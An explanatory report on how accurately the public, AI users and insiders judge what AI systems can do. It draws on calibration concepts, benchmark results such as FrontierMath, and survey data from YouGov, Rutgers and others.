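# How well the public and AI users judge what AI can do

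## What counts as a wrong belief about what AI can do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as answering questions, recognising pictures or writing code. Most products now called AI, including ChatGPT, run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to reply to users' requests. Nearly everyone has some idea of what these systems can do, including people who have never used one. Survey researchers and psychologists study where these ideas come from and how accurate they are.

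People use their beliefs about what AI can do to decide whether to give it a task, whether to check its work, what job to train for and which AI rules to support. People who overrate a system will rely on it where it fails, and those who underrate it will pass up useful help or fail to prepare for what it can already do.

### Four kinds of opinion

A capability belief is what a person thinks an AI system can do now. For software that reads photographs of skin rashes, a pollster could measure this belief by asking, "Can it identify a rash as accurately as a family doctor?" Asking whether it will be able to do so by 2035 measures an expectation. "Would you act on its answer without seeing a doctor?" measures trust, meaning willingness to rely on the system, and "Is it a good thing that clinics use it?" measures attitude, which covers liking, hope and worry.

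Polls often combine questions about what AI can do, whether people would use it, and whether it worries them, but the answers don't always line up. A patient may think the software performs better than the doctor and still refuse it, because a doctor can be held responsible for a mistake. Worry is an even weaker guide to what people think AI can do. One person may fear AI because it seems so capable, and another because it seems so unreliable and companies use it anyway. A finding that the public feels negative about AI therefore doesn't show whether the public overrates or underrates its abilities.

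Only the capability belief can be judged right or wrong today. An expectation can't be judged until its date arrives, and it can turn out badly wrong even if the matching capability belief was correct. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, of the rival company Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of the company's internal models. Anyone who said in December 2024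 that AI could not solve such problems was correct, but the median expectation was wrong by nearly three decades.

Trust and attitudes cannot be true or false in this way, though they can be more or less sensible. For example, someone can reasonably refuse a system that succeeds 95 percent of the time if its failures would kill someone.

### Calibration and bias

Few AI abilities are all or nothing, so a belief about one has to be stated as a rate before anyone can score it properly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figure that its agents, AI programs that carry out many steps on their own, finish 46 percent of the research tasks that staff delegate to them and that would take a person two to four hours. Neither yes nor no is a good answer to whether AI can do half a day of a researcher's work.

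Given success rates, we can measure a person's calibration and bias. Calibration is how closely their beliefs about success match actual success, task by task. We measure it by the mean error, which is the average size of *g* − *s*, ignoring the sign, where *g* is the person's guess for a task and *s* is the system's actual success rate. Bias is the average of *g* − *s* with the sign kept, so it is positive when the person overestimates AI on average and negative when they underestimate it.

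Suppose two people guess how often an AI system succeeds at each of five tasks, and its actual success rates are 95, 90, 60, 30 and 10 percent.

| Task | Actual success (%) | A's guess | A's error | B's guess | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 57 | −38 | 85 | −10 |
| 2 | 90 | 57 | −33 | 80 | −10 |
| 3 | 60 | 57 | −3 | 50 | −10 |
| 4 | 30 | 57 | +27 | 20 | −10 |
| 5 | 10 | 57 | +47 | 0 | −10 |
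| Bias | | | 0 | | −10 |
| Mean error | | | about 30 | | 10 |

Person A has no bias but is wrong by about 30 points on a typical task, while Person B guesses 10 points too low every time. Suppose each hands over every task they think is more likely than not to succeed. A hands over all five, including the one that fails nine times in ten. B hands over only the first two, where the system succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on average. Adding ten points to every guess would correct B's error, but no such adjustment would help A, who knows the system's average success rate and not which tasks it does well.

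(Forecasters often use "calibrated" in a looser sense, under which A would pass with full marks: of the things A rates at 57 percent, 57 percent do succeed. The task-by-task sense is stricter and suits the present question better, because people delegate particular tasks and not averages.)

If a pollster reported only average answers, A would look accurate and B would look pessimistic. Errors can also cancel between people. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 60 percent of the time, and half the public guesses 100 percent while the other half guesses 20 percent. The average guess is correct even though every person is wrong by 40 points.

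A group's median forecast can be accurate even when many of its members' forecasts are not. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a group's predictions with the actual results on several benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI systems. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40 percent and the actual result was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, a test of computer-security skills, the same group's median was 20 points too low. The FrontierMath median would be the same whether the individual forecasts were all close to 40 or ranged from 10 to 80.

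### Which system is "AI"?

Whether a belief about what AI can do is correct depends on the reference system, the product or model against which the belief is judged. For example, the belief that AI can solve a maths problem that would take a specialist several days is true of a frontier model, one of the most capable models available at a given time, but false of a free voice assistant that sets kitchen timers.

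FrontierMath is the evidence for the first half of that claim. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes it in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* as 338 original problems by expert mathematicians. The problems typically take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and at the upper end several days. The hardest 43 make up Tier 4. The model submits a short program that returns its answer and gets one point or none. When Epoch first gave such questions to language models, the best solved under 2 percent, according to Scientific American. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4.

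FrontierMath is still an imperfect measure. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, so earlier scores are less certain. OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it, though this access does not seem to explain the results. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares an earlier OpenAI model's scores on problems OpenAI could see with its scores on problems Epoch had held back. The model scored somewhat higher on the visible problems in the easier tiers (52 percent against 42), but lower on them in Tier 4 (25 percent against 55).

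The choice of reference system can matter more than any difference between respondents. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems in October. The best, which an academic team built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, while GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, solved none, and every answer it submitted contained major errors. No frontier system leads at everything. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* page ranked GPT-6 Astra first on mathematics but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of it on software engineering.

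The reference system also needs a date. Earlier in 2026, Epoch measured GPT-5.4 Pro at 38 percent on Tier 4. Because of the June corrections, this figure is not strictly comparable with the 98 percent, but the gap is far too wide for the corrections to explain. The belief that even the best AI fails most of the hardest maths tests was correct early in the year and false by autumn, so someone who held it throughout went from right to wrong.

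A researcher may reach opposite verdicts on the same person depending on whether they mark answers against the frontier or against the product that person uses. A user of a free assistant who says "AI can't do that" is underestimating the frontier but may be right about the assistant. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described two groups of users who disagree about AI largely for this reason. When OpenAI complained in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that most of the world "still thinks about AI as chatbots and better search", it was judging by its own strongest systems. That standard is legitimate, but most survey respondents have no reason to guess it, so a fair question should name the system or at least specify "the best available".

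### Uneven ability, and what "can" means

Specifying which system is meant still does not settle what to believe about it, because a single system does very hard tasks well and some easy tasks badly. Researchers often call this pattern a "jagged frontier". *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures the easy end of it. The team, all at Google, wrote elementary questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. They kept a question only if at least one leading model had got it wrong at least once and at least three out of four people, working with pen and paper, had got it right. Each question they kept has three close variants, which makes 136 families of four, or 544 questions in all.

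People and models found different things difficult. On the candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics (76 percent right) and best on questions about images (84 percent), while models did best on mathematics (98 percent) and worst on images (83 percent). Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types people found easier tended to be harder for models. The two groups answered overlapping but different sets of questions, so the order of the categories can be compared but the percentages cannot. The order matters for beliefs because people who judge an AI system as they would a colleague, assuming that anyone who can do the hard thing can do the easy one, will be misled on questions like these.

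Whether a belief about what AI can do is wrong also depends on what "can" means. Kelly and colleagues put every question to 18 models six times and calculated how often each model would be right on a single try, at least once in sixteen tries (four at each question in a family), and on all sixteen. The results for four of the models show the range.

| Model | Right on one try (%) | At least one of 16 right (%) | All 16 right (%) |
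|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 98.5 | 25.6 |

The third column shows best performance and the last shows reliable performance. On best performance the four models are almost indistinguishable, and the claim "AI can answer simple questions about pictures and words" is true of all of them. On reliable performance the top model scores more than three times as high as the bottom one, which comes from the same company and has nearly the same name. The top five models averaged 86 percent on the strict measure, and visual mistakes made up 73 percent of all wrong answers.

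The pattern of a model's errors matters as much as their rate. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, a 97.8 percent chance of success on each try would give it only about a 70 percent chance of sixteen successes in a row. The actual figure is 92.4 percent, because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. With GPT-6 Luna, four tries would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers on about a quarter of the questions. A single try is therefore good evidence of how Astra does on that question, but much weaker evidence for Luna. Even a consistent result on one question may not extend to similar ones. Among the twelve best models, most families of similar questions in which anything went wrong had only one question that the model ever got wrong, and it got the other three right on every try. Seeing an AI system miscount one set of mugs is therefore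 weak evidence that it will miscount the next.

These figures understate everyday reliability, since the team deliberately chose questions that trip models up. The human comparison is also incomplete. Individual people got 91 percent of the original questions right, below the best models' score on a single try, but nobody tested whether a person would get sixteen in a row.

Best and reliable performance also differ on the hardest problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice and it scored 13 percent each time, but it solved partly different problems, so the two runs together solved 17 percent. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a harder test, made up of 68 open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which a solution counted only if a computer could check the proof. GPT-6 Astra, which had already solved nearly all of Tier 4, solved two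 of them with one attempt at each and a budget of 300 dollars per problem. With more attempts and more money, it solved five at least once. It solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in one of three. That result dates from 1 September; by October, Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds more open problems. The question of whether AI could solve open problems in mathematics therefore had several true answers that September, depending on the problem, the budget and the number of attempts.

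### Where the beliefs come from, and who holds them

People's beliefs about what AI can do come mostly from the names of AI systems, from news, fiction and shared clips, and from their own use of the products, and hardly ever from tables like these. Each source gives only partial evidence. A headline about a proof shows AI's best performance, and a clip of a blunder shows a failure that somebody thought worth sharing. Kelly and colleagues began their work by collecting widely shared posts on X and Reddit of new models failing at simple things. Direct use gives evidence about one product, on the tasks that the user happened to bring to it.

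That unequal exposure is the reason for comparing groups. Non-users have only AI tools' names and media coverage to go on. Casual users use the tools occasionally and heavy users use them daily, though studies define these groups differently. Insiders build or research AI for a living and see systems before anyone else.

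## What does the general public believe AI can do, and how accurate is it?

Pollsters have asked the general public about AI's abilities several times since 2024, mostly in the United States. They nearly always ask people to compare AI with humans rather than guess a success rate, so nobody can calculate the public's average error or bias in percentage points. Comparisons can still show the direction of an error. Americans rate AI's mathematical ability below what the best systems have achieved, and they have expected too little of AI's progress. A minority, between roughly a tenth and a quarter depending on the question, thinks AI is more truthful than it is. Answers about jobs such as therapy or judging court cases can't be checked against an accepted fact, and people disagree partly because they have different ideas of what the job requires.

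### The Anthropic Public Record

The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned the largest of these surveys, in which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over in the United States between 1 November and 11 December 2025. YouGov drew a separate sample for each of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, aiming for about 1,000 people in most of them, with quotas for age, gender, education and race. After weighting to census figures, the national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, which covers only random sampling error. Everyone in the sample belongs to an online panel, so the survey misses people who are rarely online and who probably know AI least.

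For each of 14 workplace tasks, respondents rated on a five-point scale how well "an AI tool or application could perform this task today". These ratings measure their beliefs about what AI can do. Respondents also reported how much AI involvement in each task they would prefer in their own job.

Anthropic counts the top three points of the scale as rating AI "as good or better" than humans. By that measure, 75 percent of Americans thought AI at least matched people at research, the highest share for any of the tasks, and 44 percent thought so for service and support, the lowest. The totals include people who answered "don't know", so the other 56 percent for service and support combines them with people who rated AI worse than humans.

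Nearly half of respondents wanted no AI in their own work even for research and data analysis, where they rated it most capable. Across the tasks, people were more willing to use AI where they thought it was better. Willingness to use AI therefore ranks the tasks in about the same order as belief in its ability, but it is a badly inaccurate measure of how capable people think AI is.

Whether the 75 percent are correct depends on what they took "research" to mean. Three months earlier, YouGov had asked a smaller sample from its own panel how AI compares with professionals at "conducting scientific research", and only 44 percent rated it equal or better. People who read "research" in a list of office tasks probably thought of looking things up and summarising them, while people who read "scientific research" thought of laboratories. This is much more likely than a 31-point shift in opinion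 in three months. For customer service, which is much the same job in both surveys, the figures are far closer, at 44 and 37 percent.

For long pieces of research, 75 percent was too generous in late 2025. Anthropic's economic research cites a benchmark from METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete. On that benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from that autumn, had a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person two hours. Few employers would consider a researcher who failed half of their two-hour assignments as good as their colleagues. The claim is easier to defend for quick searches and summaries.

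### Ten jobs compared with professionals

YouGov's own survey is much smaller than Anthropic's, but its tasks are more specific. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,122 adult citizens in August 2025, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Respondents compared AI now with "people who do these things professionally" on ten tasks, then predicted how it would compare in ten years. In the table, "better" and "worse" each combine YouGov's "much" and "somewhat" answers, and the last column combines those who expected AI to be equal or better in ten years.

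| Task | AI better now (%) | About equal (%) | Worse (%) | Not sure (%) | Equal or better in ten years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 76 |
| Creating software | 29 | 24 | 27 | 20 | 64 |
| Conducting scientific research | 24 | 20 | 39 | 17 | 56 |
| Creating visual art | 20 | 24 | 42 | 14 | 52 |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20 | 21 | 43 | 17 | 55 |
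| Writing news articles | 17 | 21 | 46 | 14 | 51 |
| Driving cars | 16 | 15 | 54 | 14 | 46 |
| Providing customer service | 15 | 22 | 50 | 12 | 46 |
| Writing TV scripts | 14 | 19 | 48 | 18 | 45 |
| Conducting therapy | 11 | 14 | 58 | 17 | 35 |

People ranked AI's abilities in a sensible order, with translation and software, which are work with text and code, at the top and therapy and driving at the bottom. But respondents disagreed so widely that many must have been wrong whatever the facts were. On software, 29 percent said AI was better, 24 percent equal and 27 percent worse. Only one of those answers can be true of a given system on a given date, so at least 71 percent of the sample was either mistaken or unsure. That share was at least 61 percent for scientific research and 58 percent for translation.

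One way out is that respondents had different systems in mind, so that several answers could be right at once. That is plausible for some of them. Yet 30 percent of the sample said they never used AI tools and another 21 percent used them less than once a month, so about half were judging products they barely knew. (Use has since spread: Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* puts the share of adults who have tried a major AI tool at 72 percent.)

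The 27 percent on software should not be counted as simply an underestimate, because its accuracy also depends on the date. In August 2025, the view that AI was worse than professional programmers had some support, since METR measured a two-hour limit that autumn. By late 2026, that view was much harder to defend.

### Mathematics and medical scans

The public most clearly underrates AI in mathematics, where the facts are unusually firm. In a poll of 1,110 adult citizens from 16 to 20 July 2026, reported in YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump*, 33 percent said AI was better than humans at questions that require complex reasoning and 28 percent said it was worse. By then, it had been clear for about two months that AI could solve some of the hardest mathematical problems, according to Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics*. Very few people can understand those problems,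 let alone solve them.

Mathematics is only one kind of complex reasoning, and a respondent may have been thinking of a free chatbot that had recently got a train timetable wrong. But "worse than humans" was the wrong answer for the most advanced models. The public also rated AI lower than one might expect on factual knowledge, where 44 percent said it was better than humans and 18 percent said it was worse. Creativity was the only one of the three areas where more people favored humans (37 percent) than AI (25 percent).

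On 21 November 2026, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans about problems "that the best human mathematicians can't" solve. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come out the day before. Two days after the question, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, the proofs establish that no fast method exists for computing the permanent, a certain sum built from the entries of a square table of numbers. Anyone who answered "no" was therefore already wrong. A "yes" is harder to interpret because the question was in the future tense, so the answer covers both people who knew about the proofs and people who imagined something similar happening in 2050.

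Beliefs about AI in medicine are harder to check. In August 2025 Americans split almost evenly on diagnosis, with 41 percent rating AI equal to professionals or better and 43 percent rating it worse, but no study could settle a comparison that covers every disease and every kind of doctor. In late November, YouGov asked Britons a narrower question: whether human cancer specialists or "a specialist artificial intelligence program" were more likely to be better at spotting early breast cancer on a scan (*Which do you think is more likely to be better*, 2026). This question is more likely to be answerable because it specifies the task, the human standard and the kind of system.

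A large study in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tested something very close to that by comparing a Google system with human readers of breast scans. Two readers, usually specialist radiologists, assess each scan in the NHS. According to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026), the AI identified more invasive cancers and raised fewer false alarms. It also detected 25 percent of the cancers that had been found between screenings after a scan looked healthy. However, a third expert had to settle disagreements more often when one of the two readers was the AI. Imperial College London, whose Institute of Global Health Innovation took part, is more cautious about one part of the research, in which the AI "fared comparably to the humans" and the overall workload fell despite the extra disagreements. A Briton who thought the program was at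 least as good as the specialists had decent evidence for it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a larger and better-known trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening by radiologists working with AI or by two radiologists without it. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that AI improves radiologists' work. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial provides no evidence that AI beats radiologists, which is the comparison YouGov asked about.

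Most Americans seem to want both a human and AI to read medical scans. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March who should read scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent wanted both, 14 percent wanted a human alone and 3 percent wanted AI alone. Because respondents had to assume that AI was more accurate, their answers reflect what they prefer rather than how accurate they think AI is.

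### Expecting too little

The public has underestimated AI's future abilities more consistently than its present ones. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, the share of respondents rating AI equal to professionals or better was only 8 to 15 percentage points higher for "a decade from now" than for "now", depending on the task. Only 18 percent of Americans thought AI would be "much better" than professional programmers by 2035.

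These expectations also barely changed as AI improved. In March 2024, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) asked 1,145 people the same 22 questions about the next ten years. Over the following 17 months, the share expecting AI to equal or beat professionals stayed at 64 percent for software and 56 percent for scientific research, and fell from 77 to 76 percent for translation. The largest rise on any question was for therapy, from 28 to 35 percent, and nearly all of it came from people who had earlier been unsure. Over much the same period, the best models went from solving almost none of the FrontierMath problems to solving a large share of them.

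In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, by a small margin. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion dollars in annualised revenue by the end of 2026; by Todd's count the companies passed 100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most but also guessed too low, predicting a best score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, when models had already reached 94 percent by September.

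Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, did about as badly as everybody else, which suggests that the public's error does not come only from poor information or careless thinking. They too assumed that AI would improve at roughly its earlier pace. However, revenue and benchmark scores are imperfect measures of ability. Revenue measures sales, and developers work directly on raising benchmark scores, so these may improve faster than performance on messier work. Not every forecast was too low, as Epoch AI's check of the 2025 FrontierMath predictions showed.

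Some expectations cannot be checked for years. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39 percent of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of Anthropic's staff. Judging by the past two years, the public seems too cautious, but two years is a short record and the staff have a stake in the answer.

### How truthful people think chatbots are

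Most Americans know that AI can make mistakes. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin-Madison report, describes a survey of 2,519 adults conducted in October 2025. Seventy-four percent agreed that even a definitive answer from AI might be wrong, and 66 percent that AI may give a wrong answer to a factual question. More than half said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Forty-seven percent had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate", the usual term for a model making things up, and 40 percent said they knew what it meant.

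The mistakes appear when people explain why AI goes wrong or what would prevent it. Eom and colleagues presented several false explanations to their sample.

| Statement, in paraphrase | Agree (%) | Neither (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-written prompt always gets the truth from AI | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| AI makes things up only when someone misuses it | 15 | 36 | 49 |
| AI with an internet connection never makes things up | 9 | 24 | 68 |

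Each statement implies that AI is perfectly reliable under some condition, and no such condition is known. Even the strongest model that Kelly and colleagues tested made persistent errors. So between 9 and 18 percent of Americans overestimated AI on these statements. The middle column shows that a third of the sample had no view on whether good prompting guarantees the truth, and people with no view are likely to adopt one from the first confident person they hear, or from the chatbot.

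Other items in the survey are harder to mark right or wrong. About 26 percent agreed that generative AI, which produces text or images, can distinguish true from false, and 48 percent disagreed. Both answers are defensible, because a frontier model can check a proof that few humans could follow but can also state a falsehood fluently. About 42 percent agreed that such systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". This is right if it means that a chatbot waits for a request, but wrong if it means that programmers wrote the replies, because a language model can produce things that nobody asked for or foresaw.

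In a US survey by Public First, a research company, only 32 percent of respondents were confident that they could explain how modern AI models work. Respondents also thought the models were best at maths and weakest at sounding sympathetic, which Public First took as a sign that people were unsure of AI's strengths. It was reasonable to treat the belief about maths as a mistake when language models still struggled with arithmetic, but the belief is correct for current frontier models. Respondents may have been thinking of AI as a kind of calculator. If so, their belief became accurate without their learning anything, and a single poll taken today would wrongly suggest that they understood AI's strengths.

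### Questions without a fair standard

The public is most sceptical about AI's abilities in therapy, art and moral judgement, where its views are also hardest to prove wrong. In August 2025, only 25 percent thought AI could match a professional therapist, and only 26 percent expected it to match people at complex ethical decisions within ten years. A survey comparing the public with AI researchers helps explain why.

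*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. The researchers had all published at leading AI venues, though only about 6 percent of those invited took part. The survey listed 13 tasks and asked which of them an AI system could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel. This differs from asking whether AI can do the tasks. Someone could answer that writing a hit song doesn't require subjective experience and still think today's AI is very bad at it.

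| Task | Public: requires subjective experience (%) | AI researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68 | 43 |
| Act as a fair judge | 61 | 33 |
| Write a complex book | 56 | 34 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 26 | 16 |
| Compose evocative music | 46 | 27 |
| Compose a top-40 song | 24 | 13 |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31 | 25 |

The public gave the higher figure on all 13 tasks. The gap was widest for the judge, at 28 points, and narrowest for the scientific theory, at about 7 points.

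People's beliefs about whether AI has subjective experience can affect their judgments of what it can do. The median member of the public put the chance that any AI system had subjective experience in 2024 at 5 percent, and the median researcher at 1 percent. Suppose someone gives AI a 5 percent chance of having subjective experience and believes that matching a skilled therapist requires it. To be consistent, they can give AI at most a 5 percent chance of matching a skilled therapist. Strong results in a trial would not by themselves change their mind, because their low rating does not rest on anything they have seen AI do.

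To prove that person wrong, a researcher would need to show that therapy is only a matter of results, such as whether patients recover. Many people think it also matters that the therapist understands the patient. The disagreement starts with what a therapist's job is, before it gets to AI, and measurements can settle only part of it.

Dreksler and colleagues found that 26 percent of the public thought writing a book required subjective experience when the book was described by its sales, compared with 56 percent when it was described as complex. YouGov's question about "writing novels" doesn't specify what kind of novel, so an answer of "worse than people" might mean that AI can't produce a bestseller, which can be tested, or that its books have no subjective experience behind them, which can't be.

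A poll about AI driving can't show whether public opinion is accurate unless the pollster specifies which system is meant. In August 2025, 54 percent of Americans said AI drove worse than professionals. At the time, driverless taxis were carrying passengers in a few American cities, but most drivers knew automation only as a feature that nudges a car back into its lane.

The choice of people to compare AI with can distort answers just as badly. In the July 2026 poll, 30 percent of Americans said AI was better at thinking than the average college professor and 29 percent said it was worse. When YouGov named individuals, 52 percent said AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump, 51 percent said it was better than Joe Biden, and only 23 percent said it was better than the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Democrats were much more likely to say that AI was smarter than Republicans than that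 it was smarter than Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse. Respondents were rating the same AI each time, so their answers changed with their opinion of the people it was compared with.

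## Do AI users judge AI more accurately than non-users?

Surveys from 2026 provide little evidence that the public misjudges AI for lack of practice, although about half of the Americans who compared AI with professionals in August 2025 rarely or never used AI tools. Heavy users trust AI more than other people do and are much more likely to say they understand it, but in a large test of knowledge about AI, daily users did hardly any better than everyone else. Employees of a leading AI company rate AI's current abilities about the same as the public does.

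AI users could be more positive about AI than non-users, more confident that they understand it, or more accurate about it, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The survey data support the claim that users trust AI more, but not that they worry about it less. There is strong evidence that users are more confident that they understand AI. There is little evidence about whether they are more accurate, because none of these surveys asked people to guess AI's success rates.

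### The Rutgers knowledge test

Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers, asked 5,154 US adults to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48 percent. People who use AI every day, who make up 27 percent of adults, averaged 49 percent. Among these daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59 percent of all adults.

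Comparing daily users with all adults understates the difference between daily users and everyone else, because "all adults" includes the daily users. If daily users, who are 27 percent of adults, averaged 49, the other 73 percent must have averaged about 47.6 to bring the overall score to 48. By the same arithmetic, only about half of the others said they understood the basics. Daily users therefore lead by about 31 points in claimed understanding and about 1.4 points in scores, although rounding means the score gap could be anything from zero to nearly three. Each statement is worth 8.3 points, so a gap of 1.4 amounts to one extra correct answer for every six daily users.

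Daily users claim much more understanding than other people but score about the same. This comparison is sounder evidence of overconfidence than the gap between 49% and 82%, because the 49% is a share of questions and the 82% is a share of people. Someone can understand the basics and still get half of a hard set of statements wrong.

Whether 48 percent is a bad score depends on which answers people could choose. Someone who guessed on all 12 statements would get 50 percent on average, so if respondents had to pick "accurate" or "inaccurate", Americans did no better than chance. If they could also answer "don't know", the score is more respectable. A person who marks eight statements, gets six right and answers "don't know" to the other four also scores 50 percent, but knows more than someone who guessed. When Rutgers announced the results, it didn't list the 12 statements or mention a "don't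 know" option.

That option would also affect comparisons between users and other people, since people who think they understand AI are presumably less likely to choose it. If daily users attempted more statements than other people and got about the same number right, they also got more wrong.

The test is also only indirect evidence of what people believe AI can do. A statement such as "chatbots learn from large amounts of text" tests knowledge of how AI works, while one such as "AI with an internet connection never makes things up", which the Wisconsin researchers used in their 2025 survey, tests knowledge of what it can do. People can have one kind of knowledge without the other. Unless most of the 12 statements were about what AI can do, daily users could score 49 percent and still be much better than others at predicting what a chatbot will get right.

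The comparison also combines casual users with people who have never used AI. The 73 percent who are not daily users include 28 percent of adults who have never tried a major AI tool and 45 percent who have tried one but don't use AI every day. Their combined average could hide a difference in accuracy between the two groups.

### Trust and checking

Heavy users differ far more from other people in what they do with AI's answers. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a Morning Consult poll of 1,501 US adults, conducted between 27 and 30 May 2026 for the Washington AI Network, a forum that brings together companies, officials and campaigners. In the survey, heavy users are the 18 percent of Americans who use AI several times a day.

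| | Heavy users (%) | All adults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it | 58 | about 25 |
| Always check AI answers against another source | 34 | 15 |
| Trust the head of an AI company over their member of Congress on AI regulation | 44 | 26 |
| More likely to support a candidate who used AI to write speeches, ads or posts | 43 | 17 |

The sample included only about 270 heavy users, so the margin of error for them is roughly 6 points, but most of these gaps are much larger. Heavy users clearly view AI and the people who sell it more favourably. The Network released the poll on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors include Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft.

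In the first two rows, heavy users are more likely both to act on unchecked answers and to check every time. Both can be true partly because different people within the group do each, and partly because heavy users ask more questions. Someone who asks 30 questions a week and checks 95 percent of the answers has about a 79 percent chance of letting at least one through unchecked. Someone who asks two and checks each half the time has a 75 percent chance. The first person is much more careful, but the two would look nearly the same in the first row, so the 58 percent is poor evidence that heavy users are gullible.

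The second row exaggerates how cautious heavy users are compared with the public, because a third of Americans have never used a chatbot and have no answers to check. If the 15 percent is a share of all adults, about 22 percent of those who have used a chatbot always check its answers, compared with 34 percent of heavy users.

Checking every answer is not a sign of accurate beliefs about AI. A well-calibrated user would check the answers that are likely to be wrong and skip the rest, and a pollster would have to know what heavy users asked to see whether they do this. The subject also matters because acting on an unchecked answer is riskier when it concerns a drug dose than when it concerns how long to boil an egg. Last May, 28 percent of Americans had used a chatbot within the past week for information about a symptom or a medication, and 21 percent had used one for a legal question.

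Higher trust could be the more accurate attitude in some areas. The public underrates the best systems at mathematics, so a heavy user who trusts a frontier model with an equation is probably closer to the truth than a sceptic. The same user may be further from the truth when trusting it to read details in a picture, where leading models make persistent mistakes. The pollsters asked about AI in general, so we can't separate the two cases using their figures.

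Trusting AI also does not always mean worrying less about it. In the Rutgers survey, 48 percent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all Americans.

### Which failures people notice

People might use AI competently and still have a poor idea of how it goes wrong. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied what people know about its failures. The Carnegie Mellon University team wrote 24 short scenarios based on publicly reported incidents, each illustrating one of 12 ways generative AI can fail. In one, the participant is running a trivia night and asks a chatbot for all the African countries that start with K. In another, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks for nut-free recipes. Eight experts in responsible AI checked which failure each scenario illustrated, and the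 team then randomly assigned scenarios to 960 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Participants were widely aware of failures that show up in an AI's answers, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of those that begin when developers collect data badly or release a product too soon. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use these tools competently without knowing about the harmful ways companies sometimes develop them.

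Only the first of these findings, about knowing that chatbots invent facts, concerns what AI can do. Users could learn this through ordinary use, because they see the answers. How a developer gathered its data is a fact about the company. A user who doesn't know it can still predict quite well which questions the chatbot will get wrong, although someone who knew that the training data were skewed would have a reason to expect certain mistakes before seeing them.

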